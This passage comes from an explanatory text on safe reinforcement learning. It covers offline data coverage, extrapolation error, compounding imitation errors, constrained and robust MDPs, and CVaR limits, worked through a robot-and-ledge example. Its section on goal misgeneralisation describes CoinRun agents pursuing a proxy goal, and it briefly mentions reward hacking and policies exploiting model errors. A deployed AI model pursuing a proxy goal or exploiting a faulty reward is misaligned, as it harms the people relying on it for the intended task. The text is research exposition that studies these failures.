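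Much of the older theory required a bound on κ for every policy, so the data had to cover everything the system could reach. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) requires a bound only for the policy the learner is meant to match, usually the best one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a substantially weaker assumption. In a task with S states and H steps, on the order of S·H²·κ/m² samples are then enough to come within m of the best return, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). If κ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so designers can only estimate its κ, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

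A learner can sometimes find the best action even when κ is infinite. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) has an example with three actions whose values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, in which the data contain only the last two. Suppose the designer already knows that the values are either these or 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. The learner can then use the data on the last two actions to identify the correct set and choose the first action without having data on it, but only because the designer had already narrowed the possibilities to two.

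### A log without ledge trips

The two candidate fall rates at the ledge are 1% and 5%. If the log has n ledge trips with k falls, its probability depends on the fall rate p through the factor pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With no ledge trips, n and k are both zero and the factor is 1 for any p, so the log is equally probable under both rates, however many crossings by the long route it contains.

A few ledge trips give little evidence about the fall rate. Ten trips without a fall have a probability of 0.90 if the rate is 1% and 0.60 if it is 5%, which favours the lower rate by only 1.5 to 1. A hundred trips without a fall favour it by about 62 to 1, but if the true rate is 5%, the designers should expect to lose five robots over a hundred trips. Careful operators avoid the ledge for that reason, so logs tend to have the least data on the most dangerous places.

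The learner still has to assume something about the ledge. In the simplest method that Luo and colleagues describe, the model's transition probabilities are the frequencies in the log, and an action with no record leads to every state with equal probability. If a fall and a clean crossing are the only possible next states, the model gives the ledge a 50% chance of a fall and an expected return of −45, so the robot takes the long route. R-MAX, an older algorithm for exploration, treats any action with too few trials as earning the maximum reward at every step. With the same log, the robot would therefore cross the ledge. This optimism makes sense for a robot that can try the ledge and correct its estimate, but a robot learning from a fixed log can't make that correction.

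### Extrapolation error

A neural network's default value for an action outside the data is harder to see because nobody chose it. The network extrapolates that value from whatever data it represents as similar.

Q-learning, a family of methods that estimate the value of each action, can turn such a guess into a much larger problem. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, the method moves the estimate towards

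r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The log supplies s, a, r and s′, but the learner chooses a′ itself and may choose an action that the log never contains there. As in model exploitation, the maximum favours whatever the network overestimates, so errors that average out to zero still push the estimate upwards.

Suppose the robot takes two steps without reward before it reaches the junction between the routes, and γ = 0.9. The long route is worth 8 from the junction, and the network has learned this correctly. The ledge's true value is 4.5, but the log has no ledge trips and the network estimates 20. The update then gives the last step before the junction a value of 18 instead of 7.2, and the step before that a value of 16.2 instead of 6.48. Both values are wrong even if the log contains those steps thousands of times, because the error spreads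 backwards from an action that the log doesn't contain.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error. Besides missing data, it arises because a small sample misrepresents a random environment, and because training gives most weight to the actions that are common in the data, not to those that the new policy prefers. For a task with finitely many states, they derived the error at one state-action pair as the difference between the real and recorded transition probabilities, weighted by the value of the states they lead to, plus γ times the average error at the next pair.

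Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. They trained new agents on three kinds of data:

- all the experience of an earlier agent over a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data varied;
- the experience of another agent as it learned, with both agents training on the same data at the same time;
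- a million steps by an agent that had already mastered the task.

In all three cases, the new agent performed much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The simultaneous training is the most informative case because the two agents had the same algorithm and data and differed mainly in which one was acting. The acting agent could try an action it overrated and see the result. The other agent, which could not do this, did worse in every trial. With the expert's data, the new agent soon came to prefer actions the expert never took, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

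*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness on Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that supplied the data. These results describe the methods of 2018 and 2019. Many later methods deliberately lower the estimated value of poorly covered actions, an approach called conservative value learning. Fujimoto and colleagues instead restricted the policy to actions resembling those in the data, and proved that in a deterministic environment a policy that stays within the recorded steps has no extrapolation error. One record of each step is enough there, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. On the ledge the result can vary, so one successful trip gives very little information about the chance of a fall.

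### Drift into unfamiliar states

A policy can also leave the well-covered region through its own small mistakes. The simplest case is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the expert pilots who flew the forest drone always kept to the middle of each gap between trees. If the cloned policy makes a slight error and comes closer to a tree than any pilot did, it has no example of how to recover, so its next error is likely to be larger.

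Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that if the loss at each step is at most 1, the copy's expected extra loss over H steps is at most εH². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal argument for this bound. The copy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. At worst, it never recovers and loses 1 at each of the H − t + 1 steps from t onward. Summing these losses over all t, weighted by their probabilities, gives at most εH².

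With ε = 0.001, the sum is about 0.05 for a 10-step task and 4.9 for a 100-step task. If each mistake lost only a single step, the expected loss over 100 steps would be 0.1. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves a similar bound for discounted returns, with the square of the effective horizon in place of H².

The extra cost does grow quadratically in some tasks, but this depends on whether the system can recover from a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) measures ε in the states that the copy itself visits. If a single mistake adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most uεH. A drone that can steer back to the middle of the gap has a small u, so its extra cost grows only in proportion to H. A fall from the ledge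 adds to the cost at every remaining step, so u can be as large as H and the bound is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues proposed asking the expert what to do in the states that the copy reaches, which helps most when mistakes are easy to undo. In the worst case, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asking the expert is no better than behaviour cloning.

It is less clear how much of this applies in practice. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that a learner could solve Ross and Bagnell's own hard example perfectly after seeing one demonstration. The bound holds for a given error rate, and a good learner may reach a lower rate than the example assumes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that part of the observed advantage of questioning the expert may be unrelated to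 the length of the task. But the problem is worse for systems with continuous states and actions, such as drones. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that their errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this, so it also studies changes in how designers collect the data.

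A policy that learns by trial and error is partly protected from poor coverage, because it trains in the states that its own actions lead to. But as it improves, it enters bad states less often and collects less experience of recovering from them. Chen and colleagues describe this problem in cautious policies that gather their own data. Such a policy avoids the uncertain states around the expert's path, so its data contains few examples of them. A disturbance or a sensor error can still push the deployed system into these states.

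### How much data a guarantee needs

More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves this under two assumptions that seem favorable to the learner. First, the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of d known numerical features of each state-action pair. Second, the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary linear regression is enough for a one-step task, but in a task of H steps, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate the value of a given policy to within a constant error with 90% probability.

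With d = 20 and H = 10, that is ten billion samples, although the problem used in the proof has only 110 states and two actions. Each of its ten stages has ten ordinary states, which are in the data, and one special state, which is not. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features under one of the two actions, divided by √10. Its value is therefore √10 times theirs, and so is any error in it. When an estimate works back through all ten stages, its error grows by a factor of √10 at each stage, or 100,000 in total. At the last stage, the ordinary states give a random reward of +1 or −1, with an average of either zero or 0.00001. Telling these averages apart takes about 100,000² samples.

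The policy in the example spends all its time in the special states, so its κ is infinite and the data can fairly be said to lack coverage. The theorem is still a useful warning, because the data get the best possible result on a natural check, whether they span all the features. Wang, Foster and Kakade also identify conditions that avoid the exponential growth. Either the data are close to what the policy will meet at every stage, or the features satisfy a stronger condition, under which updating any weighted sum of the features by one step gives another such sum.

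Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a finite κ is enough. (The Foster who co-authored the 2020 paper is Dean Foster.) They kept κ at or below 16 for every policy and gave the learner two candidate value functions, which between them included the correct one for every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as S^(1/3), where S is the number of states. This growth is polynomial rather than exponential, and it hardly matters in a small task. But a robot that acts on camera images has so many possible states that these assumptions alone cannot give a useful guarantee.

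The difficulty in this case comes from states in the data that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the states that matter. In a second theorem, Foster and colleagues required the data to come from real policies, which excludes these states. Even then, the number of samples must grow either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with κ or the effective horizon.

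Some of this difficulty comes from storing the data as separate steps. Tkachuk and Weisz (2024) proved in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* that a number of samples polynomial in d, H and κ is enough, regardless of the number of states, if the log contains complete runs, the value of every policy is linear in d features, and κ is finite. This gives designers a good reason to keep complete runs in the log.

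The lower bounds all describe worst cases, so an algorithm may do much better on a real task. But they show that a safety argument cannot rest on the amount of data alone. It also needs an assumption about coverage or about the form of the value function, and it may be impossible to confirm either from the log alone.

### Missing observations and missing memory

Even complete coverage cannot help a policy that lacks an input its task requires. Suppose the ledge is dry on nine days out of ten and wet on the tenth, and the chance of a fall is 1% when it is dry and 5% when it is wet. The average chance of a fall is 1.4%, below the 1.8% at which the ledge and the long route have equal expected returns. A robot that cannot detect water will therefore learn to take the ledge every day, for an average return of 8.46. On wet days, the ledge has an expected return of only 4.5, compared with 8 for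 the long route. More training will not change the robot's choice, because no policy with the same sensors has a higher average return. A robot with a moisture sensor would take the long route on wet days and average 8.81.

A policy may also need memory. If the robot drives past a puddle on its way to the junction, the puddle may be out of view when the robot has to choose a route. A policy that responds only to the current observation cannot use earlier ones. In MDP terms, the observation is not the full state. Designers can give the policy several recent observations at once, or use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Either will work only if the puddle was visible at some point.

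*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this limit in a guarantee about regret, the difference between a policy's return and the best possible return in the same situation. When the policy cannot fully observe its situation, the guarantee weakens by the lowest regret that any fixed policy can achieve. For the robot, taking the long route on a dry day has a regret of 0.9, and taking the ledge on a wet day has a regret of 3.5. Without a moisture sensor, the robot does best by taking the ledge at random about one time in five, which keeps its expected regret to about 0.7 in either weather.

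### Goals that match only in training

A policy may have every observation it needs and still learn to respond to the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of all 100,000 standard training levels, and the agents learned to dodge enemies and obstacles and reach that end reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

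Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The reward was correct throughout, but running to the right and collecting the coin earned the same reward in every training level. More of those levels could not have separated the two goals, just as more crossings by the long route could not reveal the danger of the ledge. An engineer can distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking by measuring the reward used in training. A policy that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas these agents scored poorly.

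Further tests clarified what the agents had learned. Each agent had one network that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated the value of the current situation. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, away from the position its critic rated highest. The agents had no memory, but the researchers did not test whether that contributed to the failure.

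"Goal" here describes behaviour, and the agents may only have been repeating a habit. To check, Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that compares how probable a path is under a goal-directed policy and under an arbitrary one. In a simple grid, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong target were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths by a policy that got lost. The test becomes impractical in large environments. The distinction matters for safety because a capable policy with the wrong goal can reach worse states than one that gets stuck.

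More varied training levels help, but how much variety is needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and their agent could find coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three maze tasks in which the intended goal and an easier substitute usually coincided. Levels that separated the two had to make up about 10% of training in two of the tasks and 1% in the third.

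They also explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of the levels separate the goals. A policy that pursues the substitute goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 in average return, even if it fails completely on those levels. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore settle on either goal. If most levels separate the goals after deployment, a policy that fails on such levels will fail most of the time. Training on the levels with the highest regret reduces the problem, but the methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried sometimes failed when levels that separate the goals were very rare.

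A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent did only 3.63% better than a baseline that ignored the coin, and suggested that even this gain might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters. It reports that another agent learned the intended goal by continuing to train, without reward, on levels where the coin had been moved. The designers still had to supply those levels, so they had to know, or guess, what the original training had left out.

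Predicting which goal a policy will learn is difficult. In one maze test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests it was following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They found that shape generally mattered more than colour. The choice of objects and the details of the network probably both affect which feature an agent follows, so designers can't rely on either result as a general rule.

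The agents' preferences were nonetheless fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Most of the agents had trained on one goal and then on another. Features of the first goal still attracted them after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked those features. These agents were trained in small mazes, but many larger systems, including language models, also train in stages. If the same happens in those systems, retraining a policy on the right goal may not fully remove the wrong one.

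## Writing safety into the objective as a constraint

### A penalty sets a price

So far, the robot's reward has included the harm, with 10 for a clean crossing of the ledge and -100 for a fall. A penalty like this lets the robot accept a risk of falling in exchange for a high enough reward. With the long route worth 8, it takes the ledge if the risk of a fall is at most 1.8%. Raising the reward for a clean crossing from 10 to 20 would raise that limit to 10%, although a fall would do just as much harm as before.

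A constrained MDP keeps harm out of the reward. It asks for the policy that maximises J(π) subject to

J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) = E[C] is the expected cost return and d is a limit that the designer chooses. A higher reward no longer buys more risk. The limit is also easier to discuss with a safety engineer, since "at most two falls per hundred crossings" means something on its own and a penalty of 100 does not.

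Suppose the designers give a fall a reward of 0 and count it separately as a safety cost of 1. At the true fall probability of 5%, the ledge has an expected return of 9.5 and an expected cost of 0.05, against 8 and 0 for the long route. If the limit on expected cost is 0.02, the robot can take the ledge on at most 40% of crossings. The best policy chooses the ledge at random with a probability of 40%, for an expected return of 8.6. An expected-cost limit above zero permits some risk, and optimisation tends to produce a policy that takes as much risk as the limit permits.

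No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. The ledge is always the better route when the penalty is below 30 per fall, and always the worse one when it is above 30. At exactly 30 the routes tie, so training does not favor 40% over any other share. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports similar jumps in a simulation where a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred very high safety costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept those costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

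A developer can tune the penalty for each task, but a good value for one task may be bad for another. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares safe training methods on a set of simulated tasks. One of these methods, which subtracts costs from the reward, ended within the cost limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level and on two of the eight at the hardest.

### The Lagrangian method

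If a task has finitely many states and the designer knows its transition model, linear programming can find the best constrained policy exactly. For larger tasks, the usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which keeps the penalty but adjusts its size during training. It combines the two goals in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the current price of a unit of cost. Each round has three steps:

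1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r − λc as the reward.
2. Run the new policy and estimate its expected cost J_C(π).
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

The price therefore rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

In the ledge example, suppose that λ = 20, η = 400, and the policy always adapts fully to the current λ. The ledge is worth 9.5 − 20 × 0.05 = 8.5, so the policy takes it, at an expected cost of 0.05. The update raises λ to 20 + 400 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 32. The ledge is now worth only 7.9, so the policy switches to the long route. Its cost drops to 0, so the next update lowers λ to 32 − 400 × 0.02 = 24, and the policy returns to the ledge.

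From there, λ repeats the cycle 24, 36, 28, 40, 32. The policy takes the ledge at 24 and 28, with a fall rate of 5%, and the long route at the other three values, with a fall rate of 0%. The average over a full cycle is 2%, exactly the limit, but the designers will deploy only one of these policies, and its fall rate will be either 5% or 0%.

Real training changes the policy gradually, which reduces the swings, but the multiplier still lags behind the behaviour. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the lag to the update rule. The multiplier is a running total of past violations. Control engineers call this integral control, and it tends to overshoot. They added one term for the size of the present violation and another for how fast it is changing. The evidence on this remedy is mixed. Tomilin and colleagues found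 that it reduced violations during training on every easy task where either version had violations, while *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from the plain method even after extensive tuning.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warns that the value of λ at any given moment may allow an unsafe policy, which makes the method a poor choice when safety matters during training. Training in a simulator hurts nobody, but the swings in λ still affect which policy the designers have when training stops.

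### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy to come close to satisfying the limit. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), recalculates the weight on the constraint (the Lagrange multiplier) from scratch at each update.

CPO first runs the current policy, πₖ, and uses the results to estimate how a change in the policy would affect return and cost. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit and whose action probabilities differ from those of πₖ by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most δ. The divergence is limited because the estimates come from states that πₖ visited, so they become unreliable if the new policy visits different ones.

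For the exact version of this update, Achiam and colleagues proved that

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, from any state, that could result from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. The bound caps how far the new policy can exceed the cost limit, and smaller steps lower the cap. The cap's usefulness depends on the effective horizon, which enters squared, as in the simulation lemma. Suppose the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the policy can exceed the limit by at most 1.3. At γ = 0.99, the bound allows an excess of 140, although no policy can have a cost return above 100.

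So the bound does not guarantee that the new policy meets the limit, and it applies only to the expected cost, not to single runs. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that never exceeds the limit, but it may take very small steps at discount factors close to 1. The practical algorithm replaces the exact problem with linear and quadratic approximations estimated from samples. It sometimes reaches a policy from which no permitted step meets the limit, and then takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing the cost. The researchers also added a safety margin by penalizing the policy for states from which a learned model predicted an unsafe state soon.

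In their own experiments, CPO held the cost close to the limit while a Lagrangian method often overshot, for example when the four-legged robot first learned to run. But Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, later tested CPO on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its average cost at the end of training was above the limit on at least four of them, reaching 33.3 on the worst.

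### What an average hides

A policy can satisfy its expected-cost limit and still far exceed that limit in some runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times the limit.

Discounting can also hide accidents. At γ = 0.9, a policy that is certain to fall at step 40 still satisfies a limit of 0.02 on discounted cost. Tetteh and Fleming therefore tested policies on undiscounted costs, although the methods used discounted costs in training.

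A chance constraint limits how often a run may be bad. In the form that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give, it requires

P(C > b) ≤ q,

so that at most a share q of runs may cost more than b. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the worst runs are. For a share α, it is the average cost of the worst α of runs:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

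where F⁻¹(u) is the smallest cost that at least a share u of runs do not exceed. In a sample of 100 runs, CVaR at α = 0.1 is simply the average of the ten most costly.

The table applies both measures to three policies with the same average cost. Policy B is Tetteh and Fleming's example.

| Policy | Costs in 100 runs | Mean | P(C > 25) | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
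| A | 10 in every run | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 in 90 runs, 100 in ten | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| C | 0 in 99 runs, 1,000 in one | 10 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |

All three satisfy an expected-cost limit of 25. A chance constraint that lets 5% of runs exceed 25 rejects B but accepts C, which has by far the worst accident, because the constraint limits how many runs exceed 25 but not by how much. A limit of 25 on CVaR for the worst 10% rejects both. Meeting this limit also guarantees that fewer than 10% of runs cost more than 25, since otherwise the average of the worst tenth would be above 25. But it doesn't guarantee that the 5% chance constraint is met: if eight runs in 100 cost 26 and the rest cost nothing, the worst ten average only 20.8. CVaR at that level also doesn't distinguish B from C. A smaller α would, but the estimate would then depend on very few runs.

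Constraining CVaR can make costly runs rarer. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, *Saute RL* reports that an ordinary Lagrangian method had an average cost of about 17 during training, but a tenth of its runs had a cost of 51 or more. With a limit on CVaR, the average fell to about 1 and at least nine runs in ten had no cost, though the worst 1% still had a cost of 39 or more.

### How often trained policies break their limits

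Tomilin and colleagues trained policies on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, 24 cases in all, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per run. The plain Lagrangian method ended within the limit in 23 cases, the version with Stooke and colleagues' extra terms in 19, and ordinary training with no constraint in three. But the Lagrangian method often seemed very cautious, because it earned the highest return among methods within the limit in only two cases.

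These figures describe the end of training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked the training of four methods on a task where a simulated humanoid had to run without breaking a speed limit. Three went over the cost limit during training, though all four finished within it. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of training that policies spent violating the limit. With a standard Lagrangian method, it was 68% on a task where a car pushes an object and 81% on one where a racing car drives to a goal. Their method, which estimates disturbances to the cost and corrects for them, cut these shares to 42% and 47%. After training on a swimming task, policies that used the extra terms still violated the limit 28% or 38% of the time, depending on the underlying algorithm.

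Many final violations are small. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, the Lagrangian method finished above the limit of 25 on four of nine tasks, but exceeded it by more than 2 on only one. Their method, which corrects more strongly where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy, finished within the limit on all nine.

A policy's worst runs can far exceed the cost limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and 100 fresh runs per trained policy. For each combination of method and task, the worst tenth of runs had an average cost between 110 and 455. Most combinations also exceeded the limit on average across all runs. The exception was CPO, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139 and it earned very little reward.

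The two studies seem to disagree about the Lagrangian method. On what appears to be the same navigation task, Belouadah and colleagues report an average cost of 22, and Tetteh and Fleming report 55. Belouadah and colleagues averaged over the last 100 rounds of training, whereas Tetteh and Fleming tested only the final policy, with the randomness in its actions switched off. Differences in training may also explain some of the gap. Still, a low average cost late in training is weak evidence about the particular policy that designers deploy.

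Tetteh and Fleming also tried stronger constraints on one of the navigation tasks, including limits on CVaR and a method from *Saute RL* that adds the remaining cost allowance to the policy's input. None brought the worst tenth of runs within the limit. As the constraints tightened, return fell towards zero while the cost of the worst runs stayed about the same. But on walking and running tasks, several methods kept the worst tenth within the limit and still earned high returns. Tetteh and Fleming suggest this is because safe runs with high returns were common in those tasks and rare among dense hazards. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across eight tasks, and most of their results come from three training runs or fewer.

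### A limit checked in the wrong model

All of these policies were trained and tested in the same simulator, so model mismatch did not cause their violations. At the ledge, the robot can exceed its limit even when the method works perfectly.

The designers again set a limit of 2% on falls. In the simulator, the fall probability is 1%, so the ledge route has a return of 9.9 and satisfies the limit. If λ starts at 0, the update gives max(0, 400 × (0.01 − 0.02)) = 0, and the constraint never affects training. The robot takes the ledge every time and, in reality, falls on 5% of crossings, two and a half times the limit. The expected cost here is itself the probability of a fall, so averaging does not cause the failure. CVaR for the worst 10% has the same weakness. It is 0.1 in the simulator and 0.5 in reality, so the robot would satisfy any limit between those values in the simulator but break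 it in reality.

A log can mislead the designers in the same way. If the true fall rate is 5%, a log of only ten ledge trips will probably contain no falls. The estimated cost would then be zero, which satisfies any limit.

Model exploitation makes this worse, because policies whose cost the model underestimates pass the check more easily.

A safety margin would work if the designers knew how large the error was. Since real falls are five times as common as simulated ones, a limit of 0.4% in the simulator would let the robot take the ledge on only 40% of crossings and keep real falls at 2%. But to learn that factor of five, someone has to watch real robots fall, as statistical tests before deployment also require. The simulation lemma gives a margin without requiring any falls, because it applies to costs as well as rewards. With a model error of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, however, the true cost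 return could be about 50 higher than the estimate, so the designers would need a policy with a negative estimated cost to guarantee a limit of 25.

A limit of zero on expected cost is less sensitive to the size of the simulator's error. It rules out the ledge whether the simulator puts the chance of a fall at 1% or 5%, and fails only if the simulator gives a fall there zero probability. But few real tasks have a useful policy with no expected cost, and training from sampled runs can easily miss a rare fall. A shield can forbid the step onto the ledge. If the designers can't rule the ledge out but can say which fall probabilities are plausible, they can use a robust constrained MDP, which requires the limit to hold for all of those probabilities.

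## Optimising for the worst plausible environment

The simulator used a single fall probability of 1% for the ledge during training. Designers who distrust that figure can instead supply a range, such as 0% to 5%, and look for the policy that does best when the true value is the worst one in the range.

### The robust MDP

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set U, which contains every model that the designers treat as possible. A policy's score is its expected return under whichever of those models is worst for it, and the aim is to find

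max over π of min over P in U of J(π, P),

where J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under model P. The idea dates from 1973, according to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to solve such problems with a robust form of the Bellman equation.

The ordinary Bellman equation gives the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the average discounted value of the next state:

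V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

The robust version adds a minimum over the models in the set:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

A program can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side computed from the current guess. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

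Taking the minimum over U also counters model exploitation. If U contains the true model, the minimum includes that model's return, so the chosen policy's true return is at least its robust score, though another policy may do better. Grand-Clément extends this guarantee to sets estimated from random data. If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, the robust policy's true return is at least its robust score with probability at least 95%.

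### How wide the set must be

If training allows for fall rates up to 5%, the ledge route's worst-case return is 10 − 110 × 0.05 = 4.5, so the robot takes the long route, which returns 8. If training allows for rates only up to 1.5%, the ledge route's worst-case return is 8.35, so the robot takes the ledge. Because the true rate is 5%, its actual return is then 4.5, and it falls as often as it would after ordinary training.

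| Highest fall rate in the set | Worst-case return of the ledge | Route chosen | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | Ledge | 4.5 |
| 1.5% | 8.35 | Ledge | 4.5 |
| 2% | 7.8 | Long | 8 |
| 5% | 4.5 | Long | 8 |

The set that stops at 2% also excludes the true value, but the robot still makes the right choice because the set happens to extend past the break-even point of 1.8%. The designers have no guarantee in that case. If a set is too wide, the robot avoids ledges that are safe enough to cross.

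Designers usually start with an estimated model and treat every model within a chosen distance of it as plausible. They can use data to set the distance. If a log contains n ledge trips and no falls, they can exclude, with 95% confidence, any fall rate that would make such a log less than 5% likely. Excluding every rate above the break-even point takes 164 trips without a fall. If they have no data, they have to set the distance by judging how wrong the simulator might be, and the mathematics does not test that judgement.

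### Why the uncertainty must be separable

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each action in each state. This gives the right answer if U lets the probabilities for each state-action pair vary independently, a property called rectangularity. The worst model for the whole task then combines the worst probabilities for each pair.

In practice, uncertainties at different states are often linked. Suppose the short route has two ledges, one exposed to an east wind and the other to a west wind. The wind is steady during a run, but the designers don't know its direction. The exposed ledge has a fall rate of 1.5%, and the other has a rate of zero. In either wind the whole route has a 1.5% chance of a fall and an expected return of 8.35, so it beats the long route. A rectangular set has to allow 1.5% at both ledges at once, which neither wind can cause. The chance of a fall then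 comes to about 3% and the worst-case return to 6.7, so the robot takes the long route.

Designers accept this extra caution because the exact problem can be intractable. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with proving that solving a robust MDP is NP-hard in general, even for convex sets, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this using the problem of deciding whether a road map allows a tour that visits every town once and returns home. The N towns are the states, with a reward of 1 at home and 0 elsewhere. U contains every transition model that uses only existing roads and in which the probabilities of entering each town, like those of leaving it, add up to 1. Under the worst model, the traveller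 stays away from home for as long as possible. The return is then 1/(1 − γᴺ) exactly when the tour exists, so computing the worst case also solves the tour problem. The condition on entering each town links the transition probabilities of different states, which rectangularity forbids.

Grand-Clément shows that, for a convex set, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular, meaning separable at least by state. A set separable only by state may link the actions within a state, and the best policy may then have to choose at random. If the set is also separable by action, some best policy always picks a single action in each state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) similarly concludes that any set which works with such an equation has an equivalent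 rectangular one.

The equation also doesn't account for what the system could learn while it runs. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the system repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the designers don't know which. At γ = 0.9, the robust equation gives a value of 2.37, which is what the system earns by tossing a coin every time. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, see the result and stick with the better action, for a guaranteed 4.29. So a robust policy may guard against a danger that the system could have ruled out after one step.

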